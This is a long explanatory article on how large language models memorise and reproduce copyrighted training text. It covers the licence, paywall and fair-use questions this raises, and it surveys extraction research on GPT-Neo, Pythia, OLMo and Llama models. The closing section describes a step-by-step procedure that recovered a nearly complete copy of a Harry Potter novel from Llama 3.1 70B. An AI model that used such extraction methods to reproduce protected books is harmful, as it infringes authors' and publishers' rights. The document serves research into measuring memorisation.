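# Verbatim reproduction of copyrighted web content by large language models, and the licence and paywall problems it creates

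## How a language model comes to repeat its training text, and what permissions that text carries

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models by training them on very large collections of writing: web pages, books, news articles, software code. Most of the sentences that come out are new. Now and then, though, a model returns a passage of its training text word for word, and somebody usually owns the copyright in that passage. The owner may forbid copying altogether, or allow it only with credit, or sell the text only to subscribers. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, put the number of pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright at more than one hundred. (Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has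 represented AI companies in some of them; A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale.)

### Training on the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together determine how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. Before training, these numbers are random and the predictions are useless.

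Training corrects a model's predictions little by little. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". The training software feeds in "There are few", checks the probability the model gives to "people", the word Austen used, and adjusts the parameters very slightly to raise it. It does the same for every later token in the passage, then moves on to more text. If that text includes Lemony Snicket's line "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", training raises the probability of "sights" after the same three words. After a great many such corrections, the model gives "people", "sights" and many other words a modest probability each.

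A trained model generates text using the same prediction, but its parameters stay fixed. Given a prompt, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate rule picks one token, the software appends it to the prompt, and the cycle repeats. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Many systems instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which is why "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next.

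This procedure treats a rule of English and a sentence of Austen's in the same way. Many continuations can follow "There are few". Twenty words further into her sentence, probably only one text in the collection fits what has gone before, so no other text trains the model towards a different next word. If the collection holds fifty copies of the novel, the model trains on the same next word fifty times. The probability of the true next token can climb towards one at every step of the passage. The Copyright Office cites a test of Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20 per cent, and it assigned each later word more than 90 per cent. English grammar could not produce those figures for a sentence that means nothing, so the sentence must have appeared often in the model's training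 text.

How much repetition this takes is less clear. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab took partly trained versions of Pythia, a family of openly available models, and continued the training with a chosen sequence inserted at a fixed frequency. They compared each model with a matching one trained without the sequence. Verbatim memorisation needed a non-trivial number of repetitions. Better-trained versions memorised more of the inserted sequences, and the same tokens in shuffled order were harder to memorise than ordinary prose. This last result seems to conflict slightly with the Copyright Office's list of contributing factors, which includes how unusual a training example is. Both can be true if the easiest passages to memorise are well-formed English in wording that nobody else has used, which describes most published prose. The number of parameters has a separate effect, which experiments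 on the GPT-Neo models measured.

The Stanford researchers also looked at which parts of a prompt trigger a memorised line, using the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which ends "thank you very much". The model's prediction of "thank" depended on the name Dursley earlier in the sentence, while its prediction of "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", as it would in any English text. So a passage that the model reproduces intact contains both tokens it had to store and tokens it could predict from ordinary English.

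The chance that a model produces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If every token in a 50-token passage has probability 0.99, the model produces the complete passage about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). At 0.9 per token, the chance falls to about half a per cent (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005), but a user who sends the same prompt a thousand times still has a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing the passage at least once. Greedy decoding would return it on every attempt, because a token with probability 0.9 is always the most probable one. These figures cover only exact copies, so an attempt with one changed comma counts as a failure. Lemley and Cooper point out that many attempts that miss the exact text still yield a near-verbatim copy.

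### Memorisation, regurgitation and extraction

Three words recur in the research and in the lawsuits, and people often use them interchangeably. The standard definitions come from Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor. A model has memorised a piece of training text if someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of that particular piece. Regurgitation is the appearance of such a copy in the model's output, whatever the user had in mind. Extraction is the narrower case in which a user deliberately prompts for the copy and gets it. (Lemley and Cooper keep "regurgitation" for unintended copying only. The wider sense is handier, since nobody reading a log of old conversations can be sure what the user intended.)

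On these definitions, memorisation is a property of the model's parameters and is present by the end of training. Regurgitation and extraction may happen later, when someone uses the model. A company can stop users from seeing a memorised passage without removing it from the model, because users reach commercial models through a larger system that may filter both prompts and outputs.

Some people attribute the copying to the person writing the prompt rather than to training. The economist Tyler Cowen implied this when he mocked the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. He argued that if you measured a toothpick finely enough and translated the measurement into English, you could find today's lead article there too, so the paper might as well sue the toothpick's maker. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model, unlike a toothpick, encodes information about the text it trained on. Prompt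 length supports their answer, because the toothpick reader has to put the entire article into the measuring instructions, while a model may return hundreds of words from a short opening.

Some reproduced text is not evidence that a model has memorized it. If a prompt contains a passage and an instruction to repeat it, the output doesn't show that the model's parameters store the passage. A short match doesn't show this either. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the field's usual minimum as 50 tokens, about 37 words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book, but Cooper criticizes it for counting matches of only five words. At that length a phrase like "two cups on the table" counts, and any fluent writer might produce it. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches,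 some of them hundreds of words, as genuine.

Even a long match may not be a sign of memorisation when the text is predictable. The Stanford researchers found that a Pythia model completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appeared in the training data, where it occurred once. The model seemed to have memorised the list from a single exposure, but a version saved before training had reached the list produced the same completion.

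Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned this kind of check into a general test. They run the same prompts on comparable text that the model cannot have seen, and treat a passage as memorised only if its probability exceeds the level that unseen text reaches. On Wikipedia articles, the open model OLMo 2 reproduced the next ten tokens of unseen text about 24 per cent as often as it did for its training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent hits at that length were false. For books and the model Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold for a 50-token passage was in some cases as low as 10 to the power −27, an average of about 0.29 per token. Repeated sampling would never produce such a passage, but it can still be far more probable than unseen text and so count as memorised. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if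 it would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts.

### Recall and retrieval

A chatbot can also reproduce text it has not memorised, through a technique usually called retrieval-augmented generation. The Copyright Office illustrates it with the question of which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, turns the question into search queries. The surrounding system sends them to a search engine and places the full text of the top articles in the prompt, and the model then writes its answer. If the model copies a paragraph from an article, it copies from the prompt, much as it would if instructed to repeat something.

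Rijo (2026) stresses in *Explaining regurgitation* that text recalled from a model's parameters looks the same on screen as text retrieved from a source. However, an article published this morning cannot have come from parameters fixed last year. A linked source also suggests retrieval, though a model can recall an old article while the system displays a link to it.

The difference matters most to a publisher who wants the copying to stop, because an operator can remove a page from a search index in an afternoon, but a model's parameters have no entry to delete. The Stanford researchers tested three "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model so that it no longer produces chosen text, on 90 memorised sequences of at least 50 tokens each. The original prompts no longer drew out the text, as intended, but prompts with a few words changed, or ones that began further into the passage,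 drew out 10 to 15 more tokens of it.

### What permission the text carries

Copyright arises automatically in nearly every country once text is written down, so a web page with no copyright notice has the same protection as one marked "all rights reserved". Publishing a page online lets people read it but gives nobody a general right to republish it.

Newspapers and other subscription sites add a contract to copyright. Their terms typically limit subscribers to personal reading and forbid republication, and many now also mention AI training. Copyright applies without any agreement, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it is arguable whether these terms apply to pages collected by a crawler, an automated program that never clicks "accept".

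Under an open licence, the owner gives everyone permission in advance, on conditions. The most common licences require credit to the author, and some, including Wikipedia's, add a "share-alike" condition, meaning that anyone who adapts the text must offer the result on the same terms. A reuser who ignores the conditions generally loses the permission and is in the same position as any other unlicensed copier. Regurgitation is therefore a problem even for text whose authors welcome reuse, because a model usually reproduces a passage from its parameters without the author's name or the licence.

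Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts, but not the facts themselves. Otherwise, the first newspaper to report an election result could stop others from reporting it. In 1991 the US Supreme Court applied this principle to a telephone directory, ruling that anyone could copy its alphabetical listings. A chatbot that gives the findings of a news investigation in new sentences therefore runs a much lower legal risk than one that repeats the reporter's sentences.

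Very short or commonplace phrases may also fall outside protection. The US Copyright Office refuses to register names, titles and slogans. There is no fixed minimum length, however, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that an extract of eleven words could be protected if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The researchers' 50-token threshold is a standard of evidence for memorisation, so a shorter passage could still infringe.

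The law may allow copying that the owner has not permitted. In the United States the main defence for such copying is fair use, which covers some unlicensed uses. The University of Rochester library lists four factors that judges weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers over training on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, though the *Kadrey* judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had used material derived from the headnotes of Westlaw, a legal database, to develop its own legal search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters'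 Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still considered the fair use question unsettled on 5 November.

The European Union instead has a specific exception for text and data mining, which its 2019 copyright directive defines as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works for this purpose in scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot opt out. Everyone else, including companies, may also copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the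 owner has not reserved the right. For text online, the reservation must be machine-readable. One candidate is robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages of a website they may fetch. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting such reservations. A European developer can therefore check in principle whether its copying is allowed before it starts, while an American developer learns whether its copying was fair only after a judge rules. But the European exception covers copying for analysis and gives no right to show the text to anybody.

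### Three acts that may need permission

A single passage can raise the question of permission at three separate points, and an answer at one point does not settle the others.

The developer first copies the text to train the model. It downloads whole works, cleans them, stores them and runs them through the model. Most of the lawsuits that Lemley and Cooper count are about this stage. A court may assess parts of the stage separately. In *Bartz*, the judge considered training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books in a central library, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

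The finished model may then itself contain a copy. If a memorised passage legally counts as a copy, creating the model reproduces the work, and so does every later duplication of the parameters, such as when a company downloads an open-weight model to its own server. Lemley and Cooper explain that this would be so even if nobody ever prompted for the passage, although fair use might still excuse it. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions on whether the models before them contained copies. The Munich case concerned song lyrics in ChatGPT, and the London case concerned an image generator.

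The last stage is the display of the text to a user. The output can infringe without being an identical copy, since US courts ask whether two works are substantially similar. A filter can block the output, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Retrieval skips the middle stage, storage in the model, because the system copies the page when the question comes in and may show it moments later. The division into three stages is coarse, and according to Rijo, the publishers in the *New York Times* litigation claim copying at five.

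In the June 2025 California ruling in *Bartz*, the judge's finding on training left open whether Claude's output could infringe copyright, because the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Open licences can also treat training and output differently. The Creative Commons terms that Wikipedia uses require credit once someone shares the text with others, so a developer may be able to download an article and train on it without naming anyone, and need to give credit only when a chatbot shows the article's sentences to a reader.

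## The GPT-Neo experiment: how memorisation grows with model size

How often these questions of permission arise depends on how much text a model has memorised, and the early evidence on that was thin. In 2020, researchers identified by hand about 600 passages in the output of OpenAI's GPT-2 that it had copied from its 40 gigabytes of training text. They could find only what the model happened to write. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues instead gave a model the openings of passages from its training data and checked whether it returned the rest.

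### Four models and a public dataset

This method needs a model whose training text is public, and companies rarely publish theirs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had released both its GPT-Neo models and their training text. The models have 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters (the largest is usually called GPT-J). EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, 825 gigabytes of books, scraped web pages, source code and other text, which *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) describes as a combination of 22 datasets. Many passages in the Pile appear more than once, and one paragraph in that paper's selection occurs 40,382 times.

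The researchers split each passage into a prefix and a suffix, gave the model the prefix, and had it write 50 tokens by greedy decoding. They counted the passage as extractable only if all 50 tokens matched the true suffix. Most prefixes were 50 to 450 tokens long. Fifty tokens of the Pile average 127 characters, or 25 words, well short of the usual 37 words, probably because the Pile includes code and markup.

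GPT-J generated about one 100-token continuation per second on a single graphics processor, so testing every passage in the Pile would have taken more than 30 years. The researchers instead drew two samples. They used the first, a random sample, to estimate how much of the Pile a model had memorised. Most passages occur only a few times, so a random sample contains hardly any heavily repeated text. For the second sample, they set quotas by number of copies: 1,000 passages that occur six to eight times, 1,000 that occur 724 to 861 times, and the same number for each range between and below these, at each of several passage lengths. This sample came to roughly 500,000 passages. To count the copies, they built a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text by what follows it, so that identical passages end up next to each other.

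Because of the quotas, the sample contains far more repeated text than the Pile does. Its percentages are useful for comparing memorisation across models and prefixes, but they greatly overstate how much of an ordinary training set a model would reproduce.

### Model size, copies and prefix length

In the quota sample, the share of extractable passages rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, or a little under six points with each doubling. Carlini and colleagues call the relationship log-linear, meaning that the share rises in a straight line when model size is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The fit was almost perfect (an R² of 99.8 per cent), though it was based on only four models.

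Larger models also predict unseen text better, so the increase might not have come from memorisation. To check, the researchers gave the same prompts to the GPT-2 models, which are similar in size but were trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, against 40 per cent for the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, and its share did not grow with model size in the same way. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

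The larger GPT-Neo models mostly added to what the smaller ones had memorised. In one count, the smallest model reproduced 4,812 passages and GPT-J reproduced 14,792, including all but 293 of those 4,812. One of the 293 breaks off in the middle of "United Kingdom", leaving "Kingdo". The smallest model copied the error, while GPT-J wrote the word out correctly, so its output did not match the training text.

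The number of copies in the training data had a similar log-linear effect. Models reproduced some passages that occur only a few times, but rarely. Carlini and colleagues give no slope for this effect, but report that the 2.7-billion-parameter model, given 150 tokens of prefix, reproduced 53.6 per cent of the passages that occur 100 times.

Whoever writes the prompt chooses the prefix length, so it has nothing to do with training. GPT-J reproduced 33 per cent of the quota sample from a 50-token prefix and 65 per cent from a 450-token prefix. If the increase is linear in the logarithm of prefix length, each doubling of the prefix adds about ten percentage points. The researchers found almost no difference between passages of different total lengths at the same prefix length, which suggests that the increase is not due to long passages being easier to memorise. With the same model, a person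 who pastes in half an article is therefore much more likely to get the other half than a person who types its first sentence.

Given all but the last 50 tokens of randomly sampled 1,000-token passages, GPT-J reproduced the remaining 50 for 7 per cent of passages, the smallest GPT-Neo model for 4 per cent, and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, for 2 per cent. After allowing for text that GPT-2 XL could also complete, Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1 per cent of the Pile is extractable from GPT-J, which is the figure people quote most. The Pile is 825 gigabytes, so 1 per cent is about 8 gigabytes, the length of more than ten thousand novels, though little of it need come from novels. The passages that all four models reproduced were mostly code and boilerplate, such as the Apache software licence and website cookie notices. Those that only GPT-J reproduced included a string of famous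 quotations and the introduction to a guide to Linux, for which the 2.7-billion-parameter model wrote a fluent but different description.

### Why larger models memorise more

A larger model has more parameters to store text in, and it needs to see a text fewer times to memorise it. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of six sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and counted how many passes over 103 million tokens of Wikipedia each needed to predict 90 per cent of the next tokens correctly. Larger models needed fewer passes. The pattern held on a collection of 39 billion tokens, where the researchers counted parameter updates because repeated passes would have taken too much computation. Larger models also forgot less of what they had learned as training moved on to other text.

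Overfitting, in which a model fits its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting other text, does not account for larger models memorising more. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models had already memorised more just before overfitting began, while performance on unseen text was still improving. Differences in learning rate, the size of each correction during training, did not account for the result either, and the researchers did not claim a full explanation. Their measure is also looser than the GPT-Neo test, because the model only has to predict one token at a time and is always given the true preceding text.

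Faster learning matters most for rare text. If a small model needs twenty exposures to memorise a passage and a large one needs five, only the large one will memorise a passage with ten copies in the training data. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, found this pattern in the Pythia models, a later EleutherAI family. They sorted memorised passages into text with at least six copies in the data, text that follows a simple template such as a numbered list, and everything else, which was mostly rare text. This last group made up 4.49 per cent of what a 70-million-parameter model had memorised and 11.34 per cent of what a 12-billion-parameter model had. The template group barely grew, presumably because small models can already continue a numbered list.

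The extra memorisation in larger models may come with slower generalisation. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that when Pythia models continued training on new material, the larger ones memorised it faster but were slower to extend it correctly to related cases.

### Why the test undercounts

The test sends the model one prompt, takes one answer and demands an exact match. Each of these choices misses some memorised text.

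Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model would often produce in ordinary use. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model on *The Great Gatsby*. Given one prefix from the novel, the model has a 14 per cent chance of writing the next 50 tokens exactly. Its greedy answer differs slightly from the book, so the passage does not count as memorised under the 2022 rule. The chance that the model writes either the exact passage or one of two close variants is nearly 36 per cent. On Wikipedia articles, the same researchers could induce the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 to reproduce 1.42 per cent of passages exactly, and 2.57 per cent when they also accepted near-verbatim copies.

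Carlini and colleagues measured some of the shortfall. Using beam search, which tracks many candidate continuations and returns the most probable, raised the extractable share by just under two percentage points on average. The test can also miss memorised text when two training passages begin the same way and then diverge, because the model may complete one with the ending of the other. When the researchers searched the whole Pile for each output, the share of matches for passages with 100 copies rose from 15.8 to 32.6 per cent.

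The test can also overcount by including predictable text, but with 50-token suffixes this error is small. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2, using greedy decoding, reproduced 0.74 per cent of passages from Wikipedia articles it had trained on and 0.04 per cent of passages from articles thought to be unseen. The second figure comes from a single passage, which turned out to be in the training data. When they used their probability threshold instead of greedy decoding, the memorised share rose from 0.74 to 2.64 per cent. Even that is a minimum, because a model may have memorised passages that none of the tested prompts bring out.

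### Pythia and other model families

The GPT-Neo models are an imperfect test of the effect of size because their training data differed slightly. The Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same text in the same order. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave these models the first 32 tokens of each 2,048-token stretch of the training data and tested whether they could produce the next 32. They wanted to know whether developers could use a small model, which is cheaper to train, to predict what a large one would memorise. The table gives their results for five of the sizes, and its last column is derived from the other two.

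| Pythia model (parameters) | Share of its memorised passages that the 12-billion model also memorised | Share of the 12-billion model's memorised passages that it had memorised | Number it memorised, relative to the 12-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% | 21% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% | 43% |
| 1.0 billion | 93.1% | 51.2% | 55% |
| 2.8 billion | 90.9% | 65.8% | 72% |
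| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% | 90% |

The 12-billion model memorised nearly five times as many passages as the smallest. (*Beyond Frequency* (2025) puts the increase at about threefold, but its sample came from passages already known to be extractable.) The middle columns show that if a small Pythia model has memorised a passage, the large one almost certainly has too. But a developer can infer very little when the small model has not memorised a passage, since the 70-million model missed four fifths of what the largest memorised. Biderman and colleagues use "emergent memorization" for memorisation in a large model that cannot be predicted from small ones. They therefore advise against using a small trial run to clear a sensitive text.

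Checking a large model partway through training is also a poor way to predict what it will memorise. After about a sixth of its training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised only half of the early passages that it would hold at the end. However, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that many individual tokens of a memorised passage are already correct early in training, before the complete 32-token run is. Testing single tokens could therefore give an earlier warning.

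GPT-Neo and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, so their results don't show whether the pattern holds for models trained on other data. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, ran the 32-token test on six model families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more in every family. In OLMo 2, the number of extractable passages in the sample rose from about 39,200 at 1 billion parameters to 60,500 at 7 billion and 96,300 at 32 billion. Likewise, in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reproduced less than a 3-billion-parameter one after identical training.

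Chen and colleagues also examined which kinds of text models memorise more of as they grow. Code and mathematics made up most of what the Pythia models had memorised at every size, but the share of free-form text rose from 5.5 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 8.6 per cent at 12 billion. In the OpenLLaMA models, it rose from 21.9 per cent in the smallest to 28.1 per cent in the largest. The categories are rough (Pythia's "free text" includes scientific papers), but the trend is towards the kind of writing that authors and publishers sue over.

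Size explains much less of the difference in memorisation between model families. Chen and colleagues found that memorisation rates differed by up to a hundredfold, from nearly 10 per cent in StarCoder, which was trained only on code, down to the first OLMo models. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues had repeated their test on Meta's OPT models, which were trained on a collection that overlapped with the Pile, with duplicates removed. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. The researchers could not tell whether careful preparation of the data had prevented memorisation or whether OPT had memorised other things, because they did not have its training set.

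### How much a model can hold

All of these tests count passages. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to measure a model's total storage in bits. A model can predict part of any ordinary text without having stored it, so they trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random sequences of tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Because no token in such data can be predicted from the others, the model must have stored whatever it gets right.

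Specifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits of information (2^11 = 2,048). If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model must have stored the other ten. In general, a model that predicts a token with probability p has stored 11 + log₂ p bits about it. Morris and colleagues added this up over the whole dataset. The models stored small datasets completely. As the researchers added more sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at a ceiling proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits for each one. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the ceiling only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

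Other methods give lower figures: *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found 2 bits per parameter using invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in its own experiment with random labels. The figure evidently depends on the architecture, the training and the material, but all three agree that capacity grows in proportion to model size.

Consider, then, a model with 70 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, its capacity is

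70,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the 70-billion-parameter model were trained on the same amount, it would have one bit of storage for every 60 tokens, or roughly 45 words, so it could not store most of its training text.

But the model need not spread its storage evenly. A rough but reasonable guess is that an exact copy of a novel takes three bits per token on top of what a general knowledge of English supplies. A novel of 100,000 words is about 135,000 tokens, so it would take up about 405,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes. If the model stored nothing else, it would have room for about 620,000 such novels, which would make up less than 0.6 per cent of its training text. A thousand novels would use about 0.16 per cent of the capacity, or less than 1 per cent at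 the lowest of the three estimates, 0.8 bits per parameter. A real model also has to store grammar, facts and everything else that makes it useful, so it will not come near the maximum, but it still has ample room for a few thousand complete books.

Measurements suggest that models store text unevenly. Chen and colleagues scored each passage by the share of its tokens that the model got right, and the scores bunched near zero and at a perfect match, with little in between. Cooper and colleagues found the same unevenness among whole books in Llama 3.1 70B, using newer books by the same authors as unseen text for comparison. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 31.3 per cent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. Much of the memorised text was hard to extract. With 100,000 attempts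 per passage, a user could expect to recover 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

Morris and colleagues interpret their results on real text in a way that seems to contradict these findings. They trained models on web pages from which they had removed every repeated sequence. As the training set grew, the share of training passages that a model could complete fell until it matched the share for unseen passages, and they concluded that the remaining successes were due to general prediction. Cooper and colleagues object that the supposedly unseen text had not been cleared of near-copies of the training text, so some of those successes may have been memorisation. The experiment also removed repetition, which, together with model size, mattered most in the GPT-Neo results. Its results therefore describe the average web page rather than a best-selling novel that people quote all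 over the internet.

### Why the 2022 line does not reach today's models

Carlini and colleagues noted that the leading models of 2022 already had more than 200 times as many parameters as GPT-J, and they expected such models to memorise many passages that occur only a handful of times. The growth of rare text in the Pythia results supports this expectation, but it does not justify using the GPT-Neo trend line to estimate a specific percentage for a present-day model.

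The line passes through 40 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters and climbs 19 points for each tenfold increase, so it reaches 100 per cent at about 1.9 trillion. If the trend held, a model of that size would reproduce every passage in the quota sample, including those that occur only twice. The line must flatten before that point, but the results for models of up to 6 billion parameters do not show where.

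Training sets have also grown faster than models. At 2.5 characters per token, the Pile contains roughly 325 billion tokens, or 54 for each of GPT-J's parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. With more text per parameter, a model should memorise a smaller share of it. For example, OLMo 3 trained on 6 trillion tokens, more than OLMo 2, and Chen and colleagues found that it memorised a lower share at the same model size. However, they estimate that the total number of memorised passages rose. That total matters to a publisher because its articles may still be in the model even if the share falls.

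Developers now also remove duplicates more thoroughly than the Pile's compilers did, so models train on fewer copies of the same text. Even Llama models of nearly equal size from successive generations differ widely in how much of the same book they have memorised.

It is not clear which parameter count to use when applying the trend line to commercial chatbots. Companies often keep the counts secret, and many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters work on any given token. *Physics of Language Models* found that such a model, using 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, had only 1.3 times less capacity than an ordinary one, so the total count is probably a better guide than the active count. Chatbots also go through further training after the stage that all these experiments measure. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*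 (2026) describes research on how verbatim memorisation scales with model size after such training as still sparse.

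## Llama 3.1 and the Books3 collection: how much of a book a model holds

Copyright claims concern particular works, and a percentage for a whole training set doesn't describe any one of them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured books one at a time. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that is part of the Pile. Meta disclosed that it had trained its first Llama models on Books3, and documents in *Kadrey v. Meta* showed that it did the same with Llama 2. For Llama 3 and 3.1, Meta kept the same data practices and added books from LibGen, a pirate library.

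### The chance of an exact continuation

The researchers take the first 100 tokens of a book's text file, using the first 50 as the prefix and the other 50 as the suffix. They then move ten characters along and repeat this until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so it yields about 27,000 passages. The passages overlap because outsiders rarely know where a developer's software cut the text into pieces for training, and a model may complete a passage from one starting point but not from another a few words later.

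For each passage, they calculate the probability that the model would write the suffix exactly. They feed in all 100 tokens at once, and the model returns a probability for every possible next token at every position. The researchers look up the token that the author used at each of the 50 suffix positions and multiply the probabilities:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first suffix token given the prefix, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prefix and the first, and so on. The expected number of attempts needed to produce the exact suffix is 1/p. For a famous sentence in *Gatsby* about careless people, p was 35.2 per cent for the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, so a user would need about 2.8 attempts on average. The calculation requires no generated text, so the researchers can detect a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproduction without sending a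 thousand prompts.

They assume a common sampling rule under which the software picks only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If the author's token is outside those 40 at even one position, p is zero, and no number of attempts with that prefix will produce the exact suffix.

To have a 50 per cent chance of producing the 50-token suffix, a model must give the correct tokens an average probability of 0.986 (the fiftieth root of 0.5). Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p, the probability of producing the suffix, is at least 0.1 per cent. At that threshold, the average probability per token is 0.871, and the suffix appears once in every 1,000 attempts on average. Making 1,000 attempts gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and making about 3,000 gives a 95 per cent chance.

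The researchers summarise these probabilities for a whole book as "extraction coverage", the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose p reaches the threshold.

To check whether a threshold of one in a thousand would admit lucky guesses, the researchers tried the procedure on text that the models could not have memorised. They first tested Llama 3.1 on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training it. Apart from copyright notices and quotations from older sources, no passage reached the threshold. In Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most probable of about 62,000 passages had a roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated, even with long prefixes. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 completed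 almost nothing except widely copied text, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. The threshold is therefore strict, and the coverage figures are minimums.

### The best-memorised books and the typical one

Llama 3.1 70B, the 70-billion-parameter version, had 96.3 per cent coverage of the first Harry Potter book. The table shows how coverage falls as the threshold rises, with Llama 1 65B for comparison.

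| Minimum chance of the exact suffix | Average probability per token | Expected attempts | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.871 | 1,000 | 34.8% | 96.3% |
| 1% | 0.912 | 100 | 25.5% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 0.955 | 10 | 15.0% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.986 | 2 | 4.4% | 43.3% |

A user who supplied the right 50 tokens could therefore expect the model to produce the next 50 within two attempts for more than two fifths of the novel. The user would need at least half the book to supply all the prefixes, so coverage measures what the model has memorised and is a poor guide to how someone might pirate a novel.

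Cooper and colleagues also tried to recover the novel in one run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search with eight candidates to generate 50 tokens at a time. The software added each new stretch to the prompt and dropped the oldest 50 tokens once the prompt reached 3,000, so after the opening the model continued only from its own output. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the software replaced the stop signal with the next chapter number. This produced a nearly complete copy of the 304-page book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics. The researchers needed nine tries to find settings that worked, and longer steps made the text drift from the original. The same procedure recovered none of the text of Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*.

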